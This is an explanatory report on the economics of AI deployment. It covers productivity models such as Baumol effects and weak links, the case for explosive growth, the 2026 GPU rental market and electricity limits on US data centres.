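*Contra Acemoglu on AI* describes the four ways AI could raise productivity in Acemoglu's paper. His calculation covers AI taking over tasks and AI making people better at tasks they keep. It gives little weight to the other two, which are improvements in tasks that machines already do and new tasks that AI might create. Arnon lists similar omissions, including new products, changes in quality and any effect on innovation.

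The formula measures only the savings from doing existing tasks more cheaply, so new products are hard to include. An economist in 1900 who calculated the savings from replacing gas lamps with electric ones would have missed radio and refrigeration. The formula also leaves out declines in quality, so it overstates the gain if AI makes customer support cheaper but more annoying.

Faster research could matter more than any direct saving, because a discovery can raise productivity in industries that never use AI. The United States spends about 3.5% of GDP on research and development. If AI made that work 25% cheaper, the formula would give a one-time gain of 0.035 × 0.25, or about 0.9%. Suppose instead that laboratories kept their budgets and the number of useful results rose by a third. If TFP normally grows 1% a year and all of that growth comes from research, it would grow about 1.33% a year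 instead, which would leave it more than 3% higher after a decade than it would otherwise have been. That assumes the extra ideas are as good as the old ones and that someone can test them. Arnon notes that the effect on innovation could also be negative.

The formula also becomes unreliable when the changes are large. Hulten's theorem uses each task's share of GDP before AI arrives, but that share changes as the task gets cheaper. How it changes depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people switch towards things whose price has fallen. The table shows the gain in output when AI speeds up tasks that initially make up 30% of all costs, for elasticities of 0, 1 and 2.

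| Speed-up | Fixed proportions (0) | Constant spending shares (1) | Strong switching to cheaper tasks (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 2 times | 18% | 23% | 30% |
| 10 times | 37% | 100% | 270% |
| 100 times | 42% | 298% | 2,970% |

For a small improvement the elasticity hardly matters, and economists can safely ignore it. For a hundredfold improvement it decides almost everything.

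### The Baumol effect and weak links

The economist William Baumol studied the case where people do not switch much. In the 1960s, he and William Bowen pointed out that performing a string quartet takes four players as long as it did in Beethoven's day. Factories had become far more productive and paid higher wages, so orchestras had to raise pay too or lose their musicians, and ticket prices rose. Under this "Baumol effect", work whose productivity grows slowly becomes relatively more expensive and makes up a growing share of spending and employment.

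Suppose an economy has 100 workers. Half make software, half care for the elderly, and each produces one unit a year. Families always want one unit of software with each unit of care. AI then makes software workers ten times as productive, so the economy needs only about 9 of them and the other 91 people work in care. Output rises from 50 units of each to about 91, a gain of 82%. A second tenfold improvement raises output to about 99 units, a further gain of only 9%. By then only 1% of workers make software, so further improvements could move almost no one else into care.

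Farming followed this path. It employed around 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today, so even a very large gain in farm productivity would now barely raise national productivity.

Arnon instead assumes that the industries exposed to AI will become a larger part of the economy. Their productivity tends to grow faster anyway, so this shift would keep national growth almost 0.04 percentage points higher permanently. But their share will grow only if people buy so much more of products such as legal advice and software as prices fall that total spending on them rises. If people soon have enough, the share will shrink and the lasting boost will disappear.

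In a related group of theories, called weak-link models, a product is only as good as its worst part. Michael Kremer named a 1993 version the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Suppose a product needs ten steps and workers get each one right 90% of the time. The product then works 35% of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times). If AI raises five of the steps to 99%, the product works 56% of the time. If AI then raises the other five to 99%, the figure reaches 90%. The second round of improvements adds 34 percentage points, compared with 21 for the first, even though each step improves by the same amount. An economy like this could gain little from AI for years and then a great deal as the last weak steps improve.

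Software production looks more like a chain with weak links than a market where people switch freely. In Demirer and colleagues' data, coding agents raised the amount of code far more than the number of releases. The data cover one industry in the first months after adoption, and companies may yet find ways to speed up review.

### Could AI make growth explosive?

Some economists and AI researchers expect that AI able to do almost all work would raise growth far above anything in the past. In a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson defined "explosive growth" as growth in world output of more than 30% a year, compared with about 3% in recent decades. Growth has accelerated before; for most of history it was well below 0.1% a year.

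Under the bottleneck formula, if AI does a share *s* of all work at almost no cost and people move to the rest, output can rise to 1/(1 − *s*) times its old level. That is twice the old level when AI does half the work, 10 times when it does 90% and 100 times when it does 99%. Estimates based on 5% or 10% of tasks are therefore a poor guide to a world in which AI does nearly all of them.

The second part concerns investment. A firm that buys more machines today soon runs short of people to operate them, and the US population will grow by only about 0.3% a year over the next decade, according to the CBO forecast in Fortune. If AI and robots could do the work themselves, firms could build more workers. Suppose each $100,000 of AI and robots earned $50,000 a year after upkeep, and the owners reinvested 40% of that. The stock would then grow by:

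0.4 × 50,000 ÷ 100,000 = 20% a year

Output would grow at about the same pace as long as returns held up. The result depends heavily on the earnings. At $10,000 a year, the stock would grow by 4%.

AI could speed growth up further by doing research. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that keeping up the usual doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Ideas are getting harder to find, so steady progress requires ever more research. If productivity grows a third as fast as research effort, human research that expands by 4.5% a year produces productivity growth of 1.5%, while AI researchers whose numbers rose by 60% a year would produce 20%. Faster growth would also pay for more AI researchers, who would raise growth again.

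Critics answer with Baumol's point, citing a growth model by Aghion and colleagues (2019), which Agyekum also cites. It shows that automation can raise growth only temporarily if the tasks it cannot do become bottlenecks. Research has such tasks too. An AI might propose a thousand drugs in a day, but testing whether one prevents heart attacks over five years still takes five years. People may also want human teachers, nurses or judges even when a machine is as good, and governments may require them. If such work made up 10% of the economy and stayed as slow as it is now, output could rise at most tenfold. That would still be an enormous gain, but growth would eventually slow.

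Supporters reply that robots could take over physical work, better simulations could replace some experiments, and countries that ban automation would fall behind those that allow it. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed nine objections in 2023 and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They still concluded that high confidence in explosive growth was unwarranted, partly because nobody knows how strictly governments would regulate AI or how tight the physical limits would be.

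Government forecasters do not plan for anything close to it. In October 2026 the director of the CBO said that stabilizing the federal debt through a strong economy alone would take growth of 5% to 6% a year and was "probably not plausible" (Ma, 2026, *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone*). Past growth is good evidence about an economy in which people do most of the work, but it would be much weaker evidence if they no longer did.

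Current AI does not meet the argument's main condition, since it cannot yet do most physical work, and even in software people still decide what to release. Computing power would also limit an AI workforce. To grow by 20% a year, it would need 20% more computing power each year, unless the models or chips became more efficient.

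## Is there enough computing power to put AI to wide use?

The supply of computing power is ample for people who ask a chatbot a few questions a day, but far too small for every worker to run AI agents all day. Every answer from an AI model takes computation, so wider use of AI requires more chips. Running a trained model for its users is called inference, and most of it is done on graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many calculations at once. GPU rental prices rose steeply for most of 2026 and began to fall in the autumn.

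### How work turns into demand for chips

A language model processes text as tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. For each token, the chip fetches the model's parameters (the numbers set during training) from memory and does arithmetic with them. Processing twice as many tokens therefore takes roughly twice as much chip time.

Agents use far more tokens than chat because they work in many steps and reread the record of the job at each one. A question to a chatbot and its answer might come to 2,000 tokens. An agent that fixes a fault in a program might take 50 steps, such as opening a file, changing a line and running a test. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record and the model processes the whole record every time, the total is:

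2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2.55 million tokens

AI companies store earlier calculations so the model doesn't have to repeat them, and they often charge about a tenth of the normal price for text it has already processed. With that discount, the job costs the same as 345,000 tokens at full price, which is still about 170 times the cost of the chat exchange.

The next table compares the annual cost of two imaginary workers who each work 230 days a year.

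| | Chat user | Heavy user of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per working day | 40,000 | 8 million |
| Price per million tokens | $5 | $5 |
| Cost per day | $0.20 | $40 |
| Cost per year | $46 | $9,200 |

The price comes from *The Great GPU Shortage* by SemiAnalysis, a chip-research firm that reports paying about $5 per million tokens for its own heavy use of AI in spring 2026. The chat user has 20 exchanges a day. The heavy user resembles the developers in He and colleagues' study, whose company spent $856 per developer on Claude Code in April 2026. At $5 per million tokens, that would buy each developer about 8 million tokens per working day.

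These costs also give a rough idea of how many chips each worker needs. Suppose the whole price goes toward renting GPUs at $10 an hour, close to the rate for Nvidia's B200 in late November. The heavy user's $40 pays for four hours on one chip, or half a chip for an eight-hour day. The chat user's 20 cents pays for 72 seconds, so one chip can serve 400 such users over the same day.

The roughly 160 million workers in the United States would need about 400,000 chips if they all used AI like the chat user, and 80 million if they all used it like the heavy user. JPMorgan estimated in June that worldwide shipments of new AI chips would rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027 (Parekh, 2026, *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*). Shipments over the three years would total about 50 million chips, which are also needed to train new models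 and serve the rest of the world.

The estimate of 80 million chips is too high if part of the token price covers staff and profit, and too low if AI companies charge less than their computing costs. Many workers, such as cleaners and bricklayers, would have little use for an agent. But supplying agents to even a quarter of the workforce would take 20 million chips, more than worldwide shipments in 2026.

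### From silicon wafer to server

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all design AI chips, but the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all the advanced ones. Its main rivals are Samsung and Intel. Processing a silicon wafer typically takes three months or more, and building a new factory takes two to four years, so the number of chips made in 2027 depends largely on existing factories. SemiAnalysis reported in spring 2026 that capacity was tight on N3, one of TSMC's most advanced production processes. Phone and laptop makers compete for the same wafers.

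The next step is advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory on a base with extremely fine wiring. TSMC dominates this work too, with a process called CoWoS, though the packaging companies ASE and Amkor do some of it. A manufacturer can add packaging lines in about a year, much less time than it needs to build a chip factory. Packaging was the main limit on Nvidia's shipments in 2023, when TSMC expected the shortage to last about 18 months. By spring 2026, SemiAnalysis was singling out shortages of wafers and memory.

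AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips, because ordinary memory supplies data too slowly. SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron make almost all of it. Samsung and SK Hynix also supply about 70% of the world's DRAM, the standard working memory in computers and phones. An HBM stack takes roughly half a year to produce, and a new memory factory takes years to build. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), describes HBM as a constraint that tightens as models grow.

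High-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes up about three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as standard DRAM, so a factory that switches to HBM produces much less memory. This helps explain why the AI boom has raised the price of memory for ordinary devices. SemiAnalysis estimated that in the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common types of DRAM were heading for about four and five times their level a year earlier.

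Companies such as Foxconn, Quanta, Dell and Supermicro then build the servers. In spring 2026, customers had to wait until June or July for new systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and B300. Buyers had already reserved all the capacity due to come online before August or September. Server makers raised their prices by much more than the extra cost of the memory, so some cloud companies delayed or abandoned orders. Expensive memory therefore also reduced the number of AI servers that went into use. A finished server still needs a data centre with an electricity connection, which can take longer to arrange than the chips.

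### The rise in rents

GPU rental prices are a good test of shortage because they respond quickly to demand. A GPU should become cheaper to rent as it ages, since newer ones do more work for the money. If the price of renting an old chip rises, customers want more computing power than the newer chips can supply.

That happened to Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022. SemiAnalysis found that the rent on a one-year contract rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the price agreed two or three years earlier. When the firm looked for just 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked were sold out. SemiAnalysis also helps arrange such deals, so it knows the market first-hand but has a commercial interest in it.

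Chip rents kept rising into the autumn. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* (2026) reported in October that AI companies that were bitter rivals were forming alliances, and that executives were stepping in personally to secure computing power. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, was renting chips to two of xAI's competitors, Anthropic and Google.

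Ornn, a company that compiles rents from completed deals, recorded peaks in October and November. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026), a repost of an article by the Chinese news agency Cailianshe, gives Ornn's late-November rents and how far they had fallen from each peak. The peak rents in the table are calculated from these figures.

| Chip | Date of peak | Peak rent per hour | Late-November rent | Fall |
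|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | Mid-October | $14.30 | $10.87 | 24% |
| B200 | 8 November | $9.95 | $9.07 | 9% |
| H200 | 11 November | $7.77 | $6.53 | 16% |

SpaceX cut the rent it charges for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, roughly what its largest customers already paid. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX offered them to new tenants for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply" at the end of November. In early December, brokers told The Information that some AI start-ups were quietly trying to sublet servers they did not need (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*).

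GPU rental price indices moved in different directions. In the week to 28 November, the B200 rose 4.7% to $9.52 an hour while the B300 fell 5.7% to $10.85, and the older H100 and H200 also rose, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Indices disagree partly because they measure different things. Ornn uses completed deals, while SemiAnalysis combines prices collected from cloud companies and marketplaces with surveys of contracts, according to its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. Cloud companies can leave a posted price unchanged for months while prices in private deals change.

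The broadest evidence from December is SemiAnalysis's finding that contract rents for the B300 and the related GB300 fell 10% in November, the first monthly fall on record for most types of contract. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reported it in *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗* (2026). But by Parekh's figures, renting a B200 still cost 48% more in late November than in late August.

### Why rents fell

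SemiAnalysis attributes the fall to new supply. Nvidia and several smaller cloud companies are bringing more than 600 megawatts of capacity to market, mostly on contracts of one to three years. SpaceX is building up to 3,000 megawatts, some of it for short-term rental. New US export rules also stopped Chinese companies from using advanced chips in South-East Asian data centres, which left about 300 megawatts without tenants. SemiAnalysis calculates that 50 megawatts runs about 24,000 GB300 chips, so those 300 megawatts could run about 144,000.

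Much of this capacity will not be running until 2027, but it can lower chip rental prices before then. Buyers can now reserve 20,000 chips from February, so they have less reason to pay a very high price in December. Providers that expect many newer chips to arrive also have good reason to sign up customers for their older ones early.

Customers paid for 79% more AI tokens in November than in October, according to *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (EconoTimes, 2026). But the average price per token fell 39%, so spending grew by only 8%, compared with 40% the month before. The businesses using AI the most were also slowing their spending the most, according to Ara Kharazian, an economist at the expense-software company Ramp, in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026). If these businesses are switching to smaller models, which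 need less computation per token, demand for chips will have grown by much less than 79%.

Credit has also tightened, especially for neoclouds, which are newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. According to *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026), CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, pays about 7% on most of its debt because it has customers with top credit ratings, but investors now want 15% to 16% on its ordinary bonds. An extra 8 percentage points adds $80 million a year in interest on $1 billion of debt. Lenders usually require a financially strong customer or a guarantee from one, according to SemiAnalysis' *how to price a gpu loan*. That customer is often a hyperscaler, one of the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres. Hyperscalers can guarantee only a limited number of projects.

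Tight credit can lower rents for computing power at first, because an indebted neocloud may cut its price to fill idle machines and a start-up that cannot raise money may sublet its servers. But if neoclouds cannot borrow, they will buy fewer chips, and rents will tend to rise a year or two later.

New supply fits the evidence best. Weak demand alone would probably have lowered rents for every kind of chip and cluster. But EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the company's average rent was still going up. He said prices were falling for groups of about 5,000 chips or fewer and rising for some large, tightly connected clusters. Musk has chips to rent out, so he has an interest in saying that rents are rising, but SpaceX was also trying to rent GB300s from others for immediate use. The slowdown in spending and the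 start-ups with spare servers suggest that softer demand and tighter credit also played some part.

### Cheaper computation and total demand

The computing cost of a given level of AI ability has fallen much faster than rents have risen. In November 2022, the cheapest model that could match GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on a test of general knowledge cost $20 per million tokens. By October 2024, the cheapest cost $0.07, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*.

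Better hardware has made computing for AI cheaper. Soto and colleagues show that the cost of leading GPUs has fallen steeply relative to their calculating and memory speeds. Better algorithms matter at least as much. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every eight months. Developers can also reduce the chip time per answer by training a small model to imitate a large one, using only part of a model for each token, or storing its parameters with fewer digits.

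A model with a lower price per token can still cost more per job. If a model costs $2 per million tokens and needs 5 million tokens for a job, the job costs $10. A better model that costs $10 per million tokens but needs only 600,000 does the same job for $6. Customers also tend to move to the newest models, which are more expensive, so their bills may not fall even though the same level of ability costs far less than it did a year ago.

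Cheaper computation can also lead people to use more of it. The economist William Stanley Jevons noticed in the 1860s that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because the engines became worth using for more jobs. Suppose an AI agent can check an invoice for $1. A company might use it only for its 500 largest invoices and spend $500. At 5 cents an invoice, it might check all 20,000 and spend $1,000.

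Demand for chips rises only if token use grows by a larger factor than the computation per token falls. If a new method halves the chip time per token, total chip time rises by half when people use three times as many tokens, but falls by a quarter when they use only 50% more.

Evidence from late 2026 tentatively suggests that cheaper tokens increase demand for chips. According to Parekh's figures, B200 rents rose 48% between late August and late November, while Anthropic's token prices fell 49%. Cheaper tokens may have brought in so much extra work that chips became scarcer. But companies were also renting chips to train models, a price war between Anthropic and OpenAI pushed token prices down, and nobody has separated these effects.

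### Who goes without

The shortage of 2026 did not stop firms from starting to use AI. The share of American businesses using it rose from about 18% to 25% over the year, while GPU rents were climbing. The cost of occasional use is too small to matter much. If the price of tokens doubled, an employer would pay $92 a year for the chat user in the table. Firms that do not use AI are more likely to say they have no use for it than to say it is too expensive.

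High prices matter far more for heavy use of agents. If a programmer costs a company $150,000 a year in pay and benefits, an agent bill of $9,200 pays for itself once output rises by about 6%. At twice the token price, output would have to rise by about 12%. A company facing the higher bill would probably keep agents for its most valuable work and delay the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic have already encouraged customers to wait by offering half-price processing for jobs that can take up to 24 hours.

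AI companies also ration use directly. In March 2025 OpenAI temporarily limited image generation because demand was overloading its GPUs. In August 2025 Anthropic added weekly limits to its paid plans after some subscribers had kept its coding agent running continuously. It expected the limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. Such limits don't change the adoption rate, but they reduce the hours of work that the heaviest users can do with AI.

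The chip shortage has hurt small AI developers most. For most of 2026, large laboratories and hyperscalers, which can borrow more easily, took nearly all new chips on contracts of up to five years. Some large neoclouds stopped renting out single servers, and many asked for more money in advance. A young company could fail to get chips even if it was willing to pay the market rent. According to 凤凰网, SemiAnalysis expects the new supply to help these companies because more of it comes on contracts of three years or less.

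## Could a shortage of electricity slow deployment?

Problems getting electricity are already delaying some new data centres, though the evidence supports an average delay of months, not years. The US grid has spare power at most hours, but utilities struggle to supply a particular site during peak demand as soon as the building is ready. Power is also a small part of the cost of an AI data centre, so owners can afford expensive alternatives to the grid.

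### Energy, capacity, connections and equipment

Reports of a power shortage often mix up four limits. The first is energy, the electricity that users consume over a period, usually measured in terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. The second is capacity, the most that power stations can supply at one moment, measured in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is enough for about a million American homes, and a data centre that drew 1 GW all year would consume 8.76 TWh. A grid can have plenty of energy over the year and still lack capacity on a hot July afternoon, when many air conditioners are running.

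A data centre also needs a connection, meaning lines and substations that can carry power to its site. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* argues that delivering electricity matters far more than whether it comes from gas, nuclear or solar. Finally, builders need equipment, above all gas turbines and the transformers that change the voltage of the supply.

Each limit needs a different remedy. A new power station does not help a data centre that is waiting for a transformer. A data centre that uses less electricity at peak hours relieves a shortage of capacity, but it still needs a power line to its site.

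### Current and projected demand

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy policy, estimates that data centres worldwide used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before. Use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50%. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that all data centres together will use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity.

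The share is much higher in the United States. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory put US data-centre use at 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of national consumption. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) project 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8%, with a range of 521 to 843 TWh. They multiply the number of servers that companies are likely to install by the power each one draws, then add cooling and other overheads. The result depends heavily on how much of their computing capability the servers use. If servers that answer users' requests ran at 30% instead of 20%, and drew more power when idle, the projection would rise to 782 TWh.

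The two projections are hard to reconcile. Berkeley Lab projects that US use will grow by 457 TWh between 2024 and 2030, while the IEA projects that use worldwide will grow by 465 TWh between 2025 and 2030. In its 2025 edition, the IEA put US use in 2030 at only about 430 TWh.

The figures differ partly because the IEA expects shortages of power and chips to slow construction, whereas Smith and colleagues do not model grid limits. They also assume that every custom AI chip goes to the United States, because they have no data on how many go elsewhere. Their 649 TWh is therefore closer to what data centres would use if companies could plug in everything they are likely to buy.

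### How a data centre gets power

A developer first asks the local utility for a connection of a certain size. Engineers at the utility or the regional grid operator then study whether the existing lines can carry the load. If they can't, the developer and the utility negotiate who pays for the upgrades, and the utility orders transformers and builds a substation or new lines. The developer also needs building and environmental permits, and usually builds the data centre while the utility does its work.

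The table gives typical times for the main steps, which can overlap. The times come from Quartz, Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* and Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025).

| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Constructing a data centre | 12–18 months |
| Small gas turbine, from order to operation | 18–24 months |
| Large power transformer, from order to delivery | 2.5 years |
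| Large gas plant that reuses its waste heat | 3–4 years |
| New power plant in PJM, the largest US grid, from application to operation | Over 8 years |
| New high-voltage transmission line | 10 years or more |

A data center can't open until the slowest necessary step is finished. A site next to a strong line with spare capacity may need only a substation, and if the developer ordered the transformer early, the power can be ready when the building is. If a site needs a new transmission line, getting power could take a decade, so most developers would choose another site.

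Electrical transformers have been in short supply for several years. Their average price rose 77% between 2019 and 2025, and the United States imports about 80% of its large ones, according to figures from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie reported by Quartz. Data centres compete for transformers with factories and with the power stations that would supply their electricity.

### Why queues overstate what companies will build

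An interconnection queue is the list of power plants or large users waiting for permission and equipment to connect to the grid. At the end of 2025, plants and batteries totaling 2,060 GW were waiting in US queues, about twice the capacity of all existing American power plants. Few will operate. Of the capacity that entered the queues between 2000 and 2019, only 13% was running by the end of 2024, and developers had withdrawn 77%.

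Queues of large users have grown just as quickly. In Texas, requests reached about 226 GW, nearly four times the previous year's total, and data centres accounted for 77% of them, according to Data Center Frontier's *Project Stalled*. Wood Mackenzie counted 241 GW of planned US data centres at the end of 2025. *‘A bend in the trajectory’* (Munis, 2026) reported that only a third of that capacity was under active development.

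A place in the queue costs little compared with the value of an early connection, so developers have reason to apply to several utilities for the same project. They also request more capacity than they expect to use, because they want backup and room to grow. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centres use about 50% of their connection capacity on average. If a company plans a campus that will draw 500 MW on average and asks three utilities for 1,000 MW each, the queues will contain 3,000 MW of requests, six times the campus's average draw.

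By the same estimate, even Berkeley Lab's projection for 2030 would require only about 104 GW of new connections after 2024, less than half of the 241 GW that developers had planned.

### How many data centres are late?

In early 2026 the data firm Sightline Climate compared developers' plans with signs of construction. It found that nearly 6 GW of data centres had opened worldwide in 2025, a record, and that another 5 GW due in 2026 was under construction. Up to 11 GW more was due in 2026 but showed no sign of construction. Axios reported that building takes 12 to 18 months, so those projects could open on time only if work sped up dramatically. Sightline thought as many as half of the projects due in 2026 could be late. More than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 had been late.

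Data centre construction has not stalled, although a full count for 2026 won't be possible until the year ends. The capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to a September analysis in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Using satellite images, the IEA found that the capacity of specialised AI data centres more than tripled in 18 months. Individual projects are still far from complete. For example, OpenAI's Stargate programme had 0.3 GW running in April 2026 and plans more than 9 GW by 2029.

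Local opposition to data centres is a growing cause of delay. Residents object to rising electricity bills, noise and water use. Sightline counted more than ten new proposals for moratoriums on data centres in US states in one month, including in New York, Michigan, Virginia and Oklahoma. At that point it knew of only nine cancelled projects, so opponents had mostly delayed projects rather than stopped them.

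### The shortfall in PJM

PJM Interconnection runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. In its capacity auctions, it pays power plants to be available in a future year and pays large users who agree to cut their demand. In July 2026 it bought capacity for the year starting in June 2028 and fell 6,831 MW, or about 4%, short of its reliability requirement. The previous auction also fell short, and these were the first two shortfalls in PJM's history to affect the whole grid.

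PJM (2026) stresses that a shortfall doesn't necessarily mean blackouts. It must hold enough capacity that supply falls short only once in ten years, which takes a reserve of 20% above expected peak demand. The auction secured 14.7%. The grid can still run with the smaller reserve, but a heatwave or a few broken plants would be more dangerous.

High prices have not yet brought in much new supply. Capacity cost $325 per megawatt per day, the maximum that regulators allow and 11 times the price for 2024–25, but new plants and upgrades provided only 525 MW. One reason is that PJM held this auction only 23 months ahead, instead of more than three years ahead as it used to, which left too little time to build a large gas plant in response. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) acknowledges that the price cap can also discourage investment. Without the cap, the price would have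 been about $555.

PJM plans to fill the gap with a one-off purchase, using contracts of up to 15 years. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale electricity markets, suspended the first version of the plan for five months. Under the amended version, PJM would take bids in March 2027, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026).

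The gap may be much smaller than the auction suggested. Utilities have since lowered their forecasts of demand from large users. Howland (2026), in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*, reported in November that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies think PJM may need to buy as little as 630 MW, down from about 6,800. If that figure is right, about nine-tenths of the shortfall came from demand that utilities no longer expect by 2028. This is strong evidence that forecasts run too high, but it doesn't prove that power is plentiful, because a data centre delayed from 2028 to 2029 by a late transformer also drops out of the 2028 forecast.

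### Why buyers can pay much more for power

Epoch AI argues that power shortages will add months to the construction of US data centres, but not years. Its main reason is that electricity is cheap compared with the chips it runs. At $60 per megawatt-hour (MWh), a data centre that uses 1 GW all year pays:

8.76 million MWh × $60 ≈ $526 million

Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* puts the cost of a 1 GW data centre at about $10 billion for the building and $20 billion for the chips. If the chips last five years and the building lasts 20, the chips cost $4 billion a year and the building $0.5 billion, before interest. Electricity is then about a tenth of the total annual cost, and the next table shows how little a higher electricity price changes that total.

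| Electricity price per MWh | Electricity per year | Electricity, chips and building per year | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $0.53 billion | $5.03 billion | – |
| $120 | $1.05 billion | $5.55 billion | 10% |
| $180 | $1.58 billion | $6.08 billion | 21% |

The Asterisk estimate is several chip generations old. Enough chips to draw 1 GW probably cost more now, which would make electricity an even smaller share of the total cost.

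Delaying a data center costs its owner far more than paying triple for electricity over the same period. If the owner has already bought the chips, leaving them idle for six months wastes a tenth of their five-year life, worth about $2 billion. Paying triple for electricity costs an extra $1.05 billion a year, so the owner would roughly break even by paying triple for two years to open six months sooner.

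Paying more does less to overcome shortages for the industry as a whole than for a single company. One company can outbid a utility for a transformer, but the supply of transformers grows only when manufacturers expand their factories. Communities may also refuse a project at any price. Epoch AI's argument therefore depends on alternatives that developers can expand quickly, mainly on-site gas, solar power and reduced use at peak hours.

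### Gas plants on site

Many US developers plan to generate power from natural gas next to their data centres instead of waiting for a grid connection. Small turbines derived from jet engines can be running 18 to 24 months after they are ordered, though they can cost over 50% more than larger plants. Elon Musk's company xAI moved faster by renting turbines and running some before it had permits.

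The IEA expects on-site gas to supply 15 to 27 GW of data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. But it found that only about a fifth of the US projects had started clearing land or building. The IEA calculates that a 1 GW data centre without a grid connection needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of generators, with the extra capacity covering breakdowns and sudden swings in demand.

Those generators are scarce. Global orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, and GE Vernova, one of the three largest manufacturers, has orders stretching into 2028. Epoch AI adds up the production plans of GE Vernova and Siemens and gets more than 200 GW by 2030, which would apparently be plenty for American data centres if it all went to them. American customers provide only about 40% of GE Vernova's revenue and 20% of Siemens'. If those shares also applied to turbines, about 70 GW would go to the United States, and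 ordinary power stations would need much of it. The IEA doubts that on-site gas is necessarily faster than a grid connection for data centres at scale.

### Solar power with batteries

Solar panels and batteries avoid the turbine shortage. One proposal that Epoch AI cites is to build off-grid data centres in the Southwest, powered by solar farms, batteries and a little backup gas. It estimates that this would take about two years, compared with five to seven for a solar farm that has to join the grid. But its breakdown allows one to two years for land and permits and another one to two for construction, so some projects would take up to four.

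Land is a serious obstacle to off-grid solar power. Because solar panels produce little or nothing for much of the day, Epoch AI assumes that it takes 5 GW of panels to run 1 GW of data centres. At 30 square kilometres per gigawatt of panels, they would cover 150 square kilometres, two and a half times the area of Manhattan. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI knew of no plans for a gigawatt-scale data centre running mainly on solar power. Off-grid solar is therefore unlikely to relieve the shortage much before 2028.

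### Using less at peak hours

The quickest remedy may be for data centres to use less electricity when the grid is under most strain. One study that Epoch AI cites found that the US grid could supply 76 GW of new data centres without new power stations if the centres cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%. The cuts would be partial and spread over about 85 hours a year. With a 1% cut, the grid could supply 126 GW.

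A 0.25% cut in electricity use would cost the 1 GW data centre in the example about $13 million a year, far less than a delay of even one month. To make the cut, the owner could pause training a model or move users' requests to another region. Batteries could cover some of the gap, and the IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 GW of them by 2030. Google has already agreed to such cuts in Indiana and Tennessee.

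Flexible use depends more on contracts and software than on new machinery, so it could start within months at sites that already have a power line, but it won't help those without one. Epoch AI also warns that the 76 GW figure may be too optimistic, since nobody has tried this on such a scale. Data-centre companies resisted an earlier PJM proposal that would have made cuts in power use compulsory if too few of them volunteered. PJM is now developing "connect and manage" rules, under which large users could connect sooner if they agree to reduce demand when supplies run short.

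### Who pays?

In a capacity auction, all plants receive the same price, so extra demand from data centres can raise costs for every customer. PJM's independent market monitor attributes to data centres $6.3 billion of the July auction's $16.4 billion cost, and nearly half of the $63.6 billion cost of the last four auctions (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*).

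Rising capacity charges most directly affect businesses that use a lot of power. An energy executive quoted in Utility Dive expects the monthly capacity charge for a 10 MW industrial customer to rise from about $6,000 in 2024 to $70,000 in 2028. Households also pay part of the cost, but the July auction should change their bills little because its price was close to the previous auction's.

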